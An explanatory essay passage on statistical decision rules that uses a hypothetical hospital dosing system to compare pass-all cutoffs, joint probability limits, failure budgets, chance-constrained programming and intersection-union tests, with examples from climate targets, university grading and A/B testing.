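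Good performance in one component can therefore offset risk in another, even when every failure is non-compensable. Suppose a better calculator makes a sound system more useful, raising the benefit of releasing it from 1 to 4. The release threshold falls from 0.95 to 19/23, or about 0.83. If the system is acceptable with probability 0.90, the expected value of release rises from −1.00 to 1.70, so the hospital should now install a system that it should have withheld before.

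If a patient's death were infinitely bad, so that no benefit could offset any risk of it, the hospital could never install anything. The expected value of release would be minus infinity for every probability of acceptability below 1, and no test gives complete certainty.

Withholding the system would also have an expected value of minus infinity, because clinicians who work out doses by hand sometimes make fatal mistakes. The theory therefore cannot rank the two options. It also gives the hospital no reason to make the system safer, since a system with a 10% risk of a fatal fault and one with a one-in-a-billion risk would both have an expected value of minus infinity.

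The hospital could avoid this problem by ranking options by their risk of death and using other benefits only to break ties. It could then compare any two options, but it would have to give up any benefit, however large, to reduce the risk by one in a billion. Doctors do not behave this way. They prescribe penicillin for infections that would probably clear up without it, although the drug can cause a fatal allergic reaction.

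The argument against infinite losses is strong, but it does not establish how large a particular loss is. Defenders of pass-all rules can accept this argument and still say that the loss is large, that nobody knows how to estimate it, and that a hard limit on the chance of failure is a workable substitute for an estimate.

### Hard limits and free information

Operations researchers have studied such limits since 1959, when Charnes and Cooper introduced **chance-constrained programming**. The decision-maker looks for the cheapest or most beneficial plan among those whose probability of failure is at or below a fixed limit. The method doesn't require an estimate of how bad a failure would be. The main objection is that free information can leave a decision-maker who uses the method worse off by the method's own measure.

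*Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis* (Blau, 1974) gives an example where sample information had a negative expected value and perfect information had an even lower one. The dosing system can produce the same pattern. Suppose the hospital installs the system if the chance of an unacceptable component is at most 5%, and each installation has a benefit of 1. The current chance is 4%, so the hospital installs the system and gets a benefit of 1.

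Now someone offers a free test that detects half of all faulty systems and never flags a sound one. The test would flag this system with probability 0.02. If it does, the hospital must withhold the system. A perfect test would find a fault with probability 0.04.

| Information | Chance of installing | Benefit alone | Benefit minus expected losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further test | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
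| Test that detects half of faults | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.58 |
| Perfect test | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

If the hospital measured benefit alone, it would refuse both tests, because the imperfect test is worth −0.02 and the perfect test −0.04 by that measure. The dosing system's actual payoffs also account for the failures that the tests prevent, which makes the tests worth 0.38 and 0.76.

In a 2011 paper reprinted in *Uncertainty and Learning in Global Climate Analysis*, Schmidt, Lorenz, Held and colleagues found the same problem in climate targets. They treat a target such as 2°C as a limit on the probability of exceeding that temperature. In their example, climate sensitivity, which determines how much the planet warms for given emissions, is equally likely to be 2, 3 or 4°C, and the planner accepts a risk of up to 50%. A cheap policy keeps warming below the target only if sensitivity is 2°C, a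 mid-priced one does so if it is 2 or 3°C, and an expensive one does so in all three cases.

Without further information, the planner chooses the middling policy, which has a risk of one third. If the planner first learns the true sensitivity, the limit requires the cheap, middling or expensive policy, depending on that sensitivity. Suppose the policies cost 1, 3 and 8. The average cost after learning is 4, compared with 3 before, so the planner would pay to avoid learning the sensitivity.

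Schmidt and colleagues attribute this result to two features of the problem. The limit permits different policies after different findings, and the planner's measure of success includes the cost of meeting the target but none of the benefits. If the middling policy were permitted whatever the planner learned, the planner could keep to it and be no worse off. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about cautious decision-makers who judge each option by its lowest expected value over a set of plausible probabilities. Free information can have negative value for them only if they have to act on it. Under a hard limit, the hospital cannot ignore a test that reveals a fault.

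A hard limit also conflicts more deeply with expected-utility theory because it breaks von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. Under this axiom, mixing the same third plan into two others should not change which of the two the decision-maker prefers. Suppose the limit is 5%. Plan A costs 1 and has a 4% risk, while plan B costs 2 and has a 1% risk, so the decision-maker prefers A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the chosen plan goes ahead or a third plan with an 8% risk replaces it. The overall risk is 6% with A and 4.5% with B. Only B meets the limit, so the preference reverses. Schmidt and colleagues cite a proof by Wakker that more information can leave people worse off if they break this axiom, correctly foresee their later choices and disregard what might have happened.

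The limit also breaks the continuity axiom. If a plan's risk is exactly at the 5% limit, adding even a tiny chance of an option that is certain to fail makes it unacceptable, whatever its benefits. A decision-maker with a hard limit treats crossing it as infinitely bad and gives no weight to risks below it.

### The dispute over Blau's example

Blau's example led to a dispute that lasted more than a decade, mostly in *Management Science*. In *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis*, Charnes and Cooper (1975) described the dilemma as one Blau believed he had found, and objected that he had only sketched his wider claims about Bayesian and classical statistics.

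Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981), in *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, broadened the criticism. They compared chance-constrained programming with stochastic programming with recourse, where the planner puts a cost on correcting a shortfall after it happens. They argued that two such models can be mathematically equivalent but not economically equivalent, and called chance-constrained programming "seriously deficient as a modeling technique". Charnes and Cooper answered in their 1983 *Response* that the critics' simple example was in error. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984), in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response*, called that issue tangential and stood by their conclusions.

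A more useful exchange concerned whether a chance-constrained problem is equivalent to maximising expected utility. If it were, free information could never have a negative value. Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) derived values for sample information using a utility function. LaValle's *On information-augmented chance-constrained programs* (1986) compared the best achievable results under different kinds of information. In a 1987 *Response*, LaValle argued that Jagannathan's utility function defines a different problem, so results derived from it do not refute Blau. Jagannathan's own *Response* (also 1987) offered a counterexample to LaValle's claim that the utility function must be linear. Nau's *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* reviewed the exchange and used a numerical example to show how hard it is to explain the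 value of information within chance-constrained programming.

The critics are right about Blau's original problem. The negative values follow from the hospital's table by arithmetic alone, whatever the shape of Jagannathan's utility function. Jagannathan avoids the anomaly by weighing cost against the probability of failure, as supporters of trade-offs recommend.

Another possible repair keeps the limit but applies it to the average risk over everything the decision-maker might learn. Free information then cannot hurt, but the rule can permit absurd decisions. With a perfect test, the hospital could install the dosing system even after finding a fault, because the average risk over all possible test results would still be 4%. Schmidt and colleagues raise a similar objection. In their example, the planner could abandon emission cuts after learning that sensitivity is 4, merely because the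 risk would have been zero if sensitivity had been lower.

### Whether a hard limit can replace a price

A hard limit can work well for a single decision to release or withhold. A 5% limit on the chance of failure is the same as the release threshold of 0.95, so a hospital that uses it makes the same decision as one that sets the loss from a failure at 19, even after a test result. The anomaly arises only if the hospital also uses the limit to decide whether a test is worth running. The hospital can avoid it by requiring the test, or by valuing the test for the failures it would prevent.

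The hospital may not need an exact figure for the loss either. If its experts cannot agree whether the loss is 50 or 500 times the benefit, the release threshold is between 0.980 and 0.998. A system that is acceptable with probability 0.90 falls below this whole range, so the hospital can reject it without settling the disagreement.

But choosing a limit still implies a value for the harm. If the hospital keeps the 5% limit for a system with a benefit of 10 instead of 1, it implicitly treats the same harm as a loss of 190 instead of 19. A fixed limit is therefore a good substitute for comparing benefit with loss only among systems with similar benefits. When the benefit changes, the hospital should revise the limit, which requires that comparison.

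Schmidt and colleagues propose making this comparison openly, in what they call cost-risk analysis. The planner minimises a weighted sum of the cost and the probability of exceeding the target, where the weight is the increase in risk the planner would accept to save one unit of cost. Since the sum is linear, minimising it is equivalent to maximising expected utility, and free information cannot have a negative value. They admit that people find the weight hard to choose, but they think choosing it may still be easier than putting a monetary value on lost lives or the collapse of an ice sheet.

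More recent work puts a price on the losses that researchers can estimate and adds a penalty for the rest. The University of Hamburg's *New Study Combines Target and Cost-Risk Trade-off based Approaches for Decision Making* (2026) describes a model by Avakumović and Blanz that includes estimated damages to agriculture, labour productivity and health, which account for 58% of the risk implied by a 2°C target with a 65% safety level. Avakumović and Blanz also found that, with an updated climate model, setting a fixed target and pricing the risk lead to nearly the same outcomes. This supports the defenders' claim that a hard limit can stand in for a price, at least in that model. It also suggests that decisions should rely less on the limit as damage estimates improve.

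## The case for one limit on the chance that anything fails

A hospital that accepts a 5% chance of a false release can apply that limit to the whole dosing system or to each component separately. Supporters of a joint limit apply it to the whole system. They agree with defenders of pass-all rules that any failed component causes the full loss of 19. But the hospital cannot observe whether a component is acceptable, so supporters of a joint limit argue that it should combine its evidence on all three components into one probability before it decides.

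The release threshold of 0.95 applies to P, the joint probability that all three components are acceptable. A single component's probability matters only through its effect on P.

A cutoff of 0.95 for each component would let through the single-alarm system described earlier. Its probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.96 multiply to only 0.941, and releasing it has an expected value of −0.18.

Higher cutoffs prevent this mistake but reject some systems worth releasing. If every component must reach about 0.983, the cube root of 0.95, the joint probability of three independent components cannot fall below 0.95. But the hospital would then reject a system with probabilities of 0.999, 0.999 and 0.97, even though its joint probability is 0.968 and releasing it is worth 0.36.

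No other set of cutoffs avoids both mistakes. To accept this last system no matter which component has the 0.97, the hospital must set every cutoff at 0.97 or lower. It then also accepts a system with 0.97 for all three components, which has a joint probability of 0.913 and an expected value of −0.75.

### Trading doubt about one component against confidence in another

Under a joint limit, the probability that the alarm needs depends on the other two components. The table assumes independence.

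| Calculator and link, each | Alarm needs at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 |
| 0.999 | 0.952 |
| 0.99 | 0.969 |
| 0.983 | 0.983 |
| 0.98 | 0.989 |
| 0.97 | no value is high enough |

On a graph with one axis per component, a curved surface separates the systems that the hospital should release from the rest. A separate cutoff for each component marks out a box instead. Cutoffs of 0.95 give a box that contains every system worth releasing, along with many that are not. Cutoffs of 0.983 give a smaller box that contains only systems worth releasing but leaves some of them out.

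Greater confidence in one component can offset doubt about another, but better performance in one still cannot make up for a failure in another. Suppose further tests raise the probability that the calculator meets its requirement from 0.99 to 0.999, and do the same for the link, while the alarm stays at 0.96. The joint probability rises from 0.941 to 0.958, and release is now worth 0.16, although nobody has learned anything new about the alarm. If the calculator had instead become more accurate but no more likely to meet its requirement, the joint probability would have stayed at 0.941.

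Taking logarithms shows that this is a trade-off rule:

log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ ≥ log 0.95,

where p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the three probabilities. So the hospital can require all three components to be acceptable and still add up its evidence to judge whether they are.

### When failures are related

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the components are independent. Without that assumption, probabilities of 0.99, 0.99 and 0.96 limit the joint probability but do not determine it.

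The chances that the calculator, the link and the alarm are unacceptable are 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04. If no system ever has two bad components, the chance of at least one is the sum, 0.06, and the joint probability is 0.94. If the calculator and the link are bad only when the alarm is bad too, the chance is 0.04 and the joint probability is 0.96. In general, with failure probabilities f₁, f₂ and f₃ that sum to less than 1,

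1 − (f₁ + f₂ + f₃) ≤ P ≤ 1 − max(f₁, f₂, f₃).

Releasing this system is therefore worth between −0.20 and 0.20, depending only on how the failures are related. The hospital is exactly at the threshold if, for example, a bad calculator always comes with a bad alarm but a bad link never comes with either. The hospital can't tell how the failures are related from the three teams' reports, because each report covers only one component.

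A shared cause of failure makes a system that needs every part more likely to work, because failures that happen together affect fewer systems. It makes two back-up alarms less useful, because both are more likely to fail at once. A hospital that learns that one supplier wrote the software for both the calculator and the alarm might therefore have a reason to raise its estimate of the probability that both work, provided its estimates for each component stay the same. In practice, learning that the supplier was careless would probably lower those estimates.

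### Dividing a failure budget

The hospital can also meet its limit without knowing how the failures are related. It treats the 5% as a budget and requires

f₁ + f₂ + f₃ ≤ 0.05.

The chance that at least one component is unacceptable cannot exceed the sum of each component's chance of being unacceptable, a result called Boole's inequality. The sum includes a system with one bad component once and a system with two bad components twice, so it may overstate the chance.

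With equal shares, each component may have a failure probability of up to 0.0167, so its cutoff is 0.9833. Under independence the cutoff was 0.9830. The hospital can therefore protect against every possible form of dependence by raising each cutoff by only 0.0003.

Fixed shares are still separate cutoffs, and the hospital will reject some good systems however it divides the budget. If it gives 0.04 to the alarm and 0.005 to each of the others, it accepts the system with 0.999, 0.999 and 0.97 but rejects one with 0.99, 0.99 and 0.98, whose failure probabilities sum to only 0.04. It would accept both if it checked only the total.

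Checking the total can reject a system worth releasing. The failure probabilities of the system with 0.99, 0.99 and 0.96 add up to 0.06, so it fails the check even if its failures overlap so much that releasing it is worth 0.20. The guarantee also requires each probability to take account of everything the hospital knows. If bad results for the link cast doubt on a calculator from the same supplier, the hospital must lower the calculator's probability of being acceptable before checking the total. The budget applies to the probability that a component is unacceptable given the evidence, whereas an intersection-union test combines significance tests without dividing the error rate among them.

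### Lord's argument about measurement error

Psychologists faced this problem when they selected job applicants and students using separate cutoffs, which they called "multiple cutting scores". In *Cutting scores and errors of measurement*, Lord (1962) examined selection on two measures and concluded that the arguments for multiple cutting scores are "theoretically inapplicable" when the measures contain error. Lord had first reported the result in *Multiple Cutting Scores and Errors of Measurement* (1961).

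The argument depends on the difference between an observed score and a true score, which is what a person would score on a test without error. As Yocarini (2019) summarises in *Testing in Higher Education*, even if a pass-all rule is right for true scores, it is not the best rule for observed scores. Lord worked out how error changes the shape of the best selection region, the set of score pairs that an institution should accept.

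A two-component version of the dosing system shows the effect. Suppose the calculator and the alarm each need a true score of at least 90. The tests have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, and the hospital knows nothing else about the true scores. An observed score of 90 means a 50% chance that the component meets its requirement, 92 means 84%, and 94 means 98%. If the components are independent, the hospital multiplies the two chances and compares the result with 0.95.

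| Calculator's observed score | Alarm needs at least |
|---|---|
| 93.5 | 94.6 |
| 93.9 | 93.9 |
| 95 | 93.4 |
| 100 | 93.3 |

The region for true scores has a square corner where both scores are 90, but for observed scores the corner is higher and rounded. If the errors were twice as large, two equal scores would each have to be at least 97.8, and a score paired with a near-perfect one would have to be at least 96.6. As the errors shrink to zero, the curve approaches the square corner, and the pass-all rule becomes right for observed scores too.

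The best region can even include observed scores below the requirement. If the loss from a false release were only three sevenths of the benefit of a sound one, the release threshold would be 0.3. The hospital should then install a system whose alarm scored 89, as long as the calculator was almost certainly acceptable.

A positive correlation between the true scores is a further reason to allow trade-offs, because a good result for the calculator is then evidence that the alarm is good too. Suppose the two true scores each have a standard deviation of 3 across systems and a correlation of 0.5, and the tests are as before. Each extra point on the calculator's test then raises the best estimate of the alarm's true score by 0.12 points, compared with 0.65 for an extra point on the alarm's own test.

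Lord tested whether the conclusion depended on the mathematical model by using a different one in a second version of *Cutting Scores and Errors of Measurement* (1962; published in *Educational and Psychological Measurement* in 1963). He reached the same conclusions. In *Human Judgments Considered as Fallible Measures* (1962), he extended the analysis to people's judgments, treating each as a true value plus an error. He assumed that the errors average zero and are independent of the true value and of each other. An inspector's opinion of an alarm would count as a measurement of this kind.

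Lord's result shows that "both observed scores must clear their own cutoffs" does not follow from "both true scores must be high enough", but it does not show that the cutoffs do much harm. In the example with an error of 2 points, the corner is rounded by about 0.6 of a point, so a hospital with precise tests and well-chosen cutoffs would seldom decide differently if it used the rounded boundary instead.

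### Choosing the cutoffs and the rule together

Even an institution that keeps separate cutoffs can choose them to suit the final decision. Ben-Yashar, Nitzan and Vos (2006), in *Comparison of optimal cutoff points for single and multiple tests in personnel selection*, observe that earlier researchers had usually either set each test's cutoff separately or combined the tests into one score. They instead choose the cutoffs and the required number of passes together. Van der Linden and Vos, in *A Compensatory Approach to Optimal Selection with Mastery Scores*, take a similar approach to two successive decisions, so that earlier scores can count in the later one.

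In the 2006 model, an applicant is either suitable or unsuitable for a job. With a single test, the best cutoff R is the score at which

f₁(R) / f₂(R) = Z.

Here f₁ and f₂ describe how common each score is among suitable and unsuitable applicants. Z is the expected gain from correctly rejecting applicants divided by the expected gain from correctly accepting them. With several tests, the right-hand side becomes Z × W. For a pass-all rule over n equally accurate tests,

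W = (q / p)ⁿ⁻¹,

where p is the chance that a suitable applicant passes one test and q is the chance that an unsuitable applicant does. Since q is smaller than p, W is below 1, and the best cutoff is lower than it would be for one test alone.

Ben-Yashar and colleagues illustrate this with a company that put 127 candidates for trainee positions through 15 exercises, including one on leadership. On a scale from 0 to 100, suitable candidates averaged 74 on leadership and unsuitable ones averaged 51. The company valued a correct acceptance twice as much as a correct rejection.

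| Passes required | Best cutoff for leadership |
|---|---|
| Leadership exercise alone | 58.77 |
| 13 of 15 | 51.04 |
| 9 of 15 | 60.47 |
| 8 of 15 | 62.43 |
| 3 of 15 | 73.36 |

The best combination was a cutoff of 60.47 with nine passes required. If the company required all 15 passes, the cutoff calculated from the same equations would be about 42. If every exercise were as accurate as the leadership one and independent of the rest, only about 30% of suitable applicants would pass all 15 at the single-test cutoff of 58.77. At a cutoff of 42, about 98% of suitable applicants would pass, along with 2% of unsuitable ones.

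These figures are too good to expect in practice. The same two assessors rated every exercise over two days, so a favourable impression in one exercise could easily have affected the next. The study also had no job performance data for the 58 rejected candidates, so it predicted their performance from their scores. It counted candidates as suitable if their *average* performance across the 15 areas reached 55, which already lets strength in one area make up for weakness in another.

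A pass-all rule needs lower cutoffs when the tests all measure one thing, but higher cutoffs when they cover separate requirements, as in the dosing system. In the company's example, passing 14 exercises is evidence that an applicant is suitable, so the employer can be lenient about the fifteenth. In the dosing system, if the components are independent, good results for the calculator and the link are no evidence about the alarm, and each of them adds its own risk. An alarm on its own would need a probability of 0.95, but as one of three components with equal cutoffs, it needs 0.983.

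### What happens near many cutoffs

Adding cutoffs also puts more cases close to at least one of them, where a small measurement error can change the decision. Kroc and Olvera Astivia (2021), in *The Importance of Thinking Multivariately When Setting Subscale Cutoff Scores*, study this effect in psychological scales with several subscales. In their first example, people pass if they score no lower than one standard deviation below the average on every subscale, and a result is unreliable if a shift of 0.2 standard deviations could change it. With one subscale, 84% pass and about 9% of results are unreliable. With two uncorrelated subscales, 70% pass and 16% of results are unreliable. With two subscales correlated at 0.85, only 10% of results are unreliable.

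For larger numbers of subscales, they use a different measure. They take the people who score within two standard deviations of the average on every subscale, and measure what share of them also fall within a limit on combined distance from the average. The first condition defines a box, and the second defines a rounder region at its centre. As the number of subscales grows, more of the box lies in its corners, outside the round region. By this measure, about 25% of the group is unreliably classified with four subscales. With ten, the share is about half even when the correlations are 0.9, and about 90% when the subscales are uncorrelated.

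The second measure exaggerates the problem. Someone who scores 0.7 standard deviations above average on each of ten uncorrelated subscales has a combined distance of 2.2 and counts as unreliably classified, although all ten scores are far from any cutoff. With the 0.2 margin from the opening example, the unreliable share for ten uncorrelated subscales would be about 28%, compared with 4% for one. This sevenfold increase still supports the recommendation to set cutoffs jointly.

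Among other methods, Kroc and Olvera Astivia suggest a single limit on the combined distance from the average, adjusted for correlations. This suits a screening test that looks for unusual people. It would not suit the dosing system, because an outstanding alarm is as far from the average as a terrible one. For that system, the hospital needs the joint probability itself.

### Simulated students and real grading rules

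Dutch universities have debated the same choice. Most require students to pass every course, but in 2011 the psychology programme at Erasmus University Rotterdam began to let first-year students offset a low grade with a high one. Supporters of the change argued that an average grade is more reliable than a single grade. Yocarini points out that the argument depends on assumptions that may be false, such as errors of equal size across courses, enough courses for the errors to cancel out, and high correlations between grades. The argument also has a gap, because a university can measure a student's average precisely and still know little about whether the student has mastered every course.

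Yocarini tested 15 grading rules on simulated students, using the records of 821 real ones to make the scores realistic. The simulation covered 144 combinations of test reliability, correlation, number of courses and number of resits, with 500 sets of 2,000 students for each. Grades ran from 1 to 10. The table gives the average results for the simplest rules.

| Rule | All students misclassified | Qualified students who fail | Unqualified students who pass |
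|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 5.5 | 6% | 2% | 62% |
| At least 5.5 in every course | 24% | 31% | 21% |
| Average of at least 6 | 14% | 3% | 55% |
| At least 6 in every course | 17% | 37% | 14% |
| Average of at least 6.5 | 23% | 5% | 44% |
| At least 6.5 in every course | 10% | 42% | 7% |

The trade-off rules rarely fail a qualified student but often pass an unqualified one, and the pass-all rules do the reverse. Both misclassify fewer students when the tests are more reliable. When reliability rises from 0.4 to 0.8, the error rate of the 5.5 rules falls from 8% to 4% for the average and from 28% to 19% for the pass-all version.

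The 6% and 24% measure how often measurement error changes each rule's result. Yocarini's code applies each rule to the students' true scores and compares the result with the same rule applied to their observed scores, so "qualified" has a different meaning in each row. A student with a true score of 5 in one course and 8 in all the others is qualified under the first rule and unqualified under the second. The figures therefore can't show which rule is better at finding students who have mastered every course. A test of Lord's claim would use one fixed standard, such as a true score of 5.5 in every course, and compare how well different rules for observed scores identify the students who meet it.

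The totals also depend on how many students are close to the standard. The error rates imply that only about 7% of the simulated students had a true average below 5.5, so a rule can pass most of these students and still misclassify few overall. Similarly, only about 9% truly reached 6.5 in every course. A university mainly worried about unqualified graduates would learn more from the last column, and Yocarini recommends less compensation in advanced, specialised courses for this reason.

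### The reply for separate cutoffs

Defenders of separate cutoffs can accept Lord's mathematics and still prefer their approach for practical reasons. A cutoff published in advance is easy to audit because an inspector only has to compare one result with one number. The hospital can leave the alarm decision to specialists who know nothing about calculators, and those specialists can tell when their work is finished. Under a joint limit, a change in the calculator's figure may determine whether the alarm passes. A joint limit may also require a model of how failures are related, which the hospital usually lacks.

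Another difficulty with a joint limit is that very high probabilities for some components can offset a lower one for another, and very high probabilities are the hardest to justify. The hospital accepts an alarm at 0.97 because the calculator and the link are at 0.999. If their teams were overconfident and the correct probability for each was 0.98, the joint probability would be 0.932 and release would have an expected value of −0.37. Separate cutoffs are also vulnerable to overconfidence. Three teams that report 0.99 when they should report 0.97 all clear a cutoff of 0.983, but the joint probability is only 0.913.

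Defenders point out that measurement error affects trade-off scoring too. A Dutch article, *Een vergelijking van compensatoir en conjunctief toetsen in het hoger onderwijs* (2015), compares trade-off and pass-all grading in higher education. It finds that universities usually justify trade-offs by the low reliability of grades, but that trade-offs mainly change which mistake is more common. A university that fails fewer capable students this way may pass more students who have not met the learning objectives. The article recommends treating the choice of rule and the precision of its results as separate questions.

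That is a good objection to averaging grades, but it is weaker against a joint limit. An average can be high even when one component is probably unacceptable. The probability that all components are acceptable cannot exceed the probability for the weakest one, so the hospital would reject an alarm with a probability below 0.95 of being acceptable, however well the calculator did.

The disadvantage of separate cutoffs depends on how the hospital sets them. Suppose each team reports a probability of 0.999, 0.98 or 0.96, each equally likely, and both the reports and the components are independent. There are 27 possible sets of reports.

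| Rule | Systems released | Average value per system |
|---|---|---|
| Joint probability of at least 0.95 | 37% | 0.136 |
| At least 0.98 for each component | 30% | 0.112 |
| At least 0.983 for each component | 4% | 0.035 |
| At least 0.95 for each component | 100% | −0.195 |

The best separate cutoffs in this example are 0.98. With them, the hospital loses 0.024 per system it considers, or 18% of the value it could have gained, because it rejects systems with two reports of 0.999 and one of 0.96 but accepts those with three reports of 0.98. A hospital might reasonably accept this loss in exchange for a simpler procedure. Cutoffs of 0.983 seem only slightly more cautious, but with them the hospital loses 74% of the value. With cutoffs of 0.95, it does worse than if it had released nothing.

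A shared failure budget would avoid most of this conflict. If the hospital adds the three failure probabilities and releases the system when they total at most 5%, it makes the same decision as under the joint limit in all 27 cases, without a model of how failures are related. The teams can still work separately, and an inspector can check the addition. But the teams must report probabilities instead of verdicts, and the alarm's team still needs a target. The hospital could give each team an equal share of about 1.7% and let one team use what the others don't need. If the calculator and the link each had a failure probability of 0.1%, the alarm could then have one of up to 4.8%.

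## How errors accumulate across many different requirements

A hospital can use a failure budget only if its assessors estimate how likely each component is to be unacceptable. Many assessors instead run a significance test, which limits how often an unacceptable component passes. The hospital can set that limit at 5% for every component, and a system with an unacceptable component will still have at most a 5% chance of passing every test. But each added component makes it harder for a sound system to pass.

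### The intersection-union test

Berger (1980), in *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, considers a buyer who must decide from measurements whether a product meets several standards. The example is upholstery fabric, for which a 1978 specification set nine standards for properties such as strength, colourfastness and flammability. The buyer tests each property separately and accepts the fabric only if it passes all nine tests.

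Each test has a level, α, the highest probability that it passes a property that misses its standard. In the dosing system, the alarm's team could test at a level of 0.05 by requiring the alarm to catch all of 299 simulated dangerous orders. An alarm that catches 99% of dangerous orders would pass about 5% of the time, and a worse one would pass less often.

The null hypothesis, which the buyer keeps unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it, is that at least one standard is unmet. Statisticians call the procedure an **intersection-union test**. The null hypothesis is a union of possibilities, one for each standard, and the buyer rejects it only at the intersection of the individual rejections, where every test passes. The proof that the whole procedure has level α takes two lines. Suppose component j is unacceptable. Then

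P(all tests pass) ≤ P(test j passes) ≤ α.

All the tests can pass only if test j passes, which gives the first inequality. The second is the definition of α. The proof does not use the number of tests or assume that they are independent. The fabric buyer therefore does not need a model of how nine properties vary together, which Berger thinks would be very hard to build.

The bound is usually tight. The chance of a false release comes close to α when one component just misses its requirement and all the others are far above theirs, because the decision then depends on a single test. Systems with more faults are less likely to pass. If α is 5% and two components are unacceptable, with independent tests, both pass at most 0.25% of the time.

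Some rules never reject a product whose measurements are all at least as good as those of a product they accept. Berger also uses a 1952 theorem by Lehmann to show that, under further conditions, no other such rule with the same level accepts good products more often. Liu and Berger (1993), in *Uniformly More Powerful, One-Sided Tests for Hypotheses About Linear Inequalities*, construct a more powerful test for normally distributed measurements. When the measurements are independent, Lehmann's theorem implies that this test must sometimes accept one product and reject another with better measurements, which a hospital would find hard to defend to the supplier of the rejected product.

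### When one success is enough

Correcting for the number of tests is necessary when a single success is enough. Suppose a company tests a drug on four outcomes, each at the 2.5% level, and plans to claim success if any of them improves. If the drug does nothing and the tests are independent, the company has a 9.6% chance of at least one positive result. It can bring this chance below 2.5% by dividing each test's level by four, which is called the Bonferroni correction.

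The error rate depends on what someone concludes from the tests. As Rubin (2026) explains in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, a researcher who runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level, and concludes that at least one effect exists if any test succeeds, has up to a 64% chance of error when there are no effects. If the researcher instead waits for all 20 tests to succeed before concluding that every effect exists, the chance of error is at most 5% when any effect is missing.

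*Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) is guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, for trials that measure several outcomes, or endpoints. According to RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, the draft described 2.5% as the widely accepted limit on the chance of a false positive conclusion. The FDA lists **co-primary endpoints**, where a drug must show a benefit on every endpoint, among the cases that do not increase this chance or that need no statistical adjustment.

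Co-primary endpoints can safely be tested at a looser level than 2.5% each only if drugs rarely help with one endpoint alone. The 2.5% level is stricter than necessary for a drug that affects neither of two endpoints, because independent tests would both succeed only 0.06% of the time. Testing each endpoint at 15.8% would raise this to 2.5% and reject fewer good drugs, and Rubin notes that researchers may raise the level of each test to make up for low power. But a drug that works very well on one endpoint and not at all on the other, which is Berger's worst case, would then succeed almost 16% of the time.

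### The price in false rejections

Every additional test gives a sound system another chance to fail. If each of ten independent tests has a power of 0.9, meaning it passes an acceptable component 90% of the time, a fully sound system passes all ten only 35% of the time, and the hospital would reject about two sound systems in three.

Raising α would restore some of the lost power but weaken the guarantee. The hospital can instead collect more data on each component. With ten components, it can keep the chance of rejecting a sound system at or below 10% by allowing each test a 1% chance of rejecting a sound component, which means a power of 0.99. By Boole's inequality, the 10% bound holds even when the tests are dependent. The last column of the table shows how much data each component then needs, for a test of a normally distributed average at a level of 0.05.

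| Components | Sound systems that pass, at a power of 0.9 each | Power each test needs for 90% to pass | Data per component, relative to a single component |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.900 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 73% | 0.967 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 35% | 0.990 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 12% | 0.995 | 2.1 |

As the number of components increases, the data needed for each one grows slowly, but the hospital also has more components to test. With 20 components, it needs about 42 times as much data in total as with one.

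*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) applies this adjustment at the music-streaming company Spotify. An A/B test gives a new version of a product to a random group of users and compares them with users of the old version. Spotify's rule requires an improvement on at least one success metric, such as minutes of music played. It also requires evidence that no guardrail metric, such as minutes of podcasts played, has fallen by more than a set margin.

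This rule needs a different correction for each type of metric. The company divides α by the number of success metrics, because one success is enough. It leaves α unchanged for the guardrails, because all of them must pass. With G guardrails, it also divides the tolerated chance of rejecting a good change by G + 1, counting the success metrics together as one. Without this last correction, ten independent guardrails with 80% power each would all pass less than 11% of the time.

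Schultzberg and colleagues simulated the full rule with five success metrics and five guardrails. The full rule also checks for significant declines and for faults in the experiment itself. They aimed to ship at least 80% of good changes. When all the metrics were independent, the rule shipped 26% of good changes with no correction, 32% when they divided only α, and 86% with their method. When the metrics were almost perfectly correlated, these figures rose to 62%, 76% and 95%. Because the method protects against the worst case, it requires more data than necessary when metrics move together.

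Schultzberg and colleagues report that teams hesitate to make some metrics guardrails because the experiment would need too many users. If a team still considers those metrics when it decides, it applies requirements whose error rates nobody has calculated.

### The probability of a fault after every test passes

A fixed 5% error rate seems to conflict with the expected-loss argument, in which each component adds its own risk. Suppose each component has a 90% chance of being sound before testing, independently of the others. Suppose also that each test has a level of 0.05 and a power of 0.9, and that an unacceptable component passes exactly 5% of the time. The table shows the results for 100,000 systems with three components and 100,000 with twenty.

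| | Three components | Twenty components |
|---|---|---|
| Fully sound systems | 72,900 | 12,158 |
| Fully sound systems that pass every test | 53,144 | 1,478 |
| Systems with a fault | 27,100 | 87,842 |
| Systems with a fault that pass every test | 990 | 194 |
| Share of passing systems that are fully sound | 98% | 88% |

With twenty components, 0.2% of faulty systems pass the tests, compared with 3.7% with three components. Both rates are below the guaranteed limit of 5%. But a twenty-component system that passes still has a 12% chance of containing a fault, because few twenty-component systems are sound and most of the sound ones fail a test.

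The hospital's decision depends on the probability that a fault exists given that every test has passed, not on the error rate, which is the probability that every test passes given that a fault exists. At the release threshold of 0.95, the hospital should install the three-component system, where release is worth 0.63 on average, and withhold the twenty-component one, where release is worth −1.32. With these figures, it should withhold any system with more than eight components, even if every test passes.

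Before testing, the odds that a given component is sound are 9 to 1. A pass multiplies those odds by the power divided by α, 0.9/0.05 = 18, which gives 162 to 1 and leaves about a 0.6% chance of a fault. Across twenty components, the chance that at least one is faulty is about 12%. For a 0.95 probability that all twenty are sound, the hospital would have to lower α to about 0.02 while keeping the power at 0.9. The hospital would then be correcting for the number of components, although the error guarantee does not require it.

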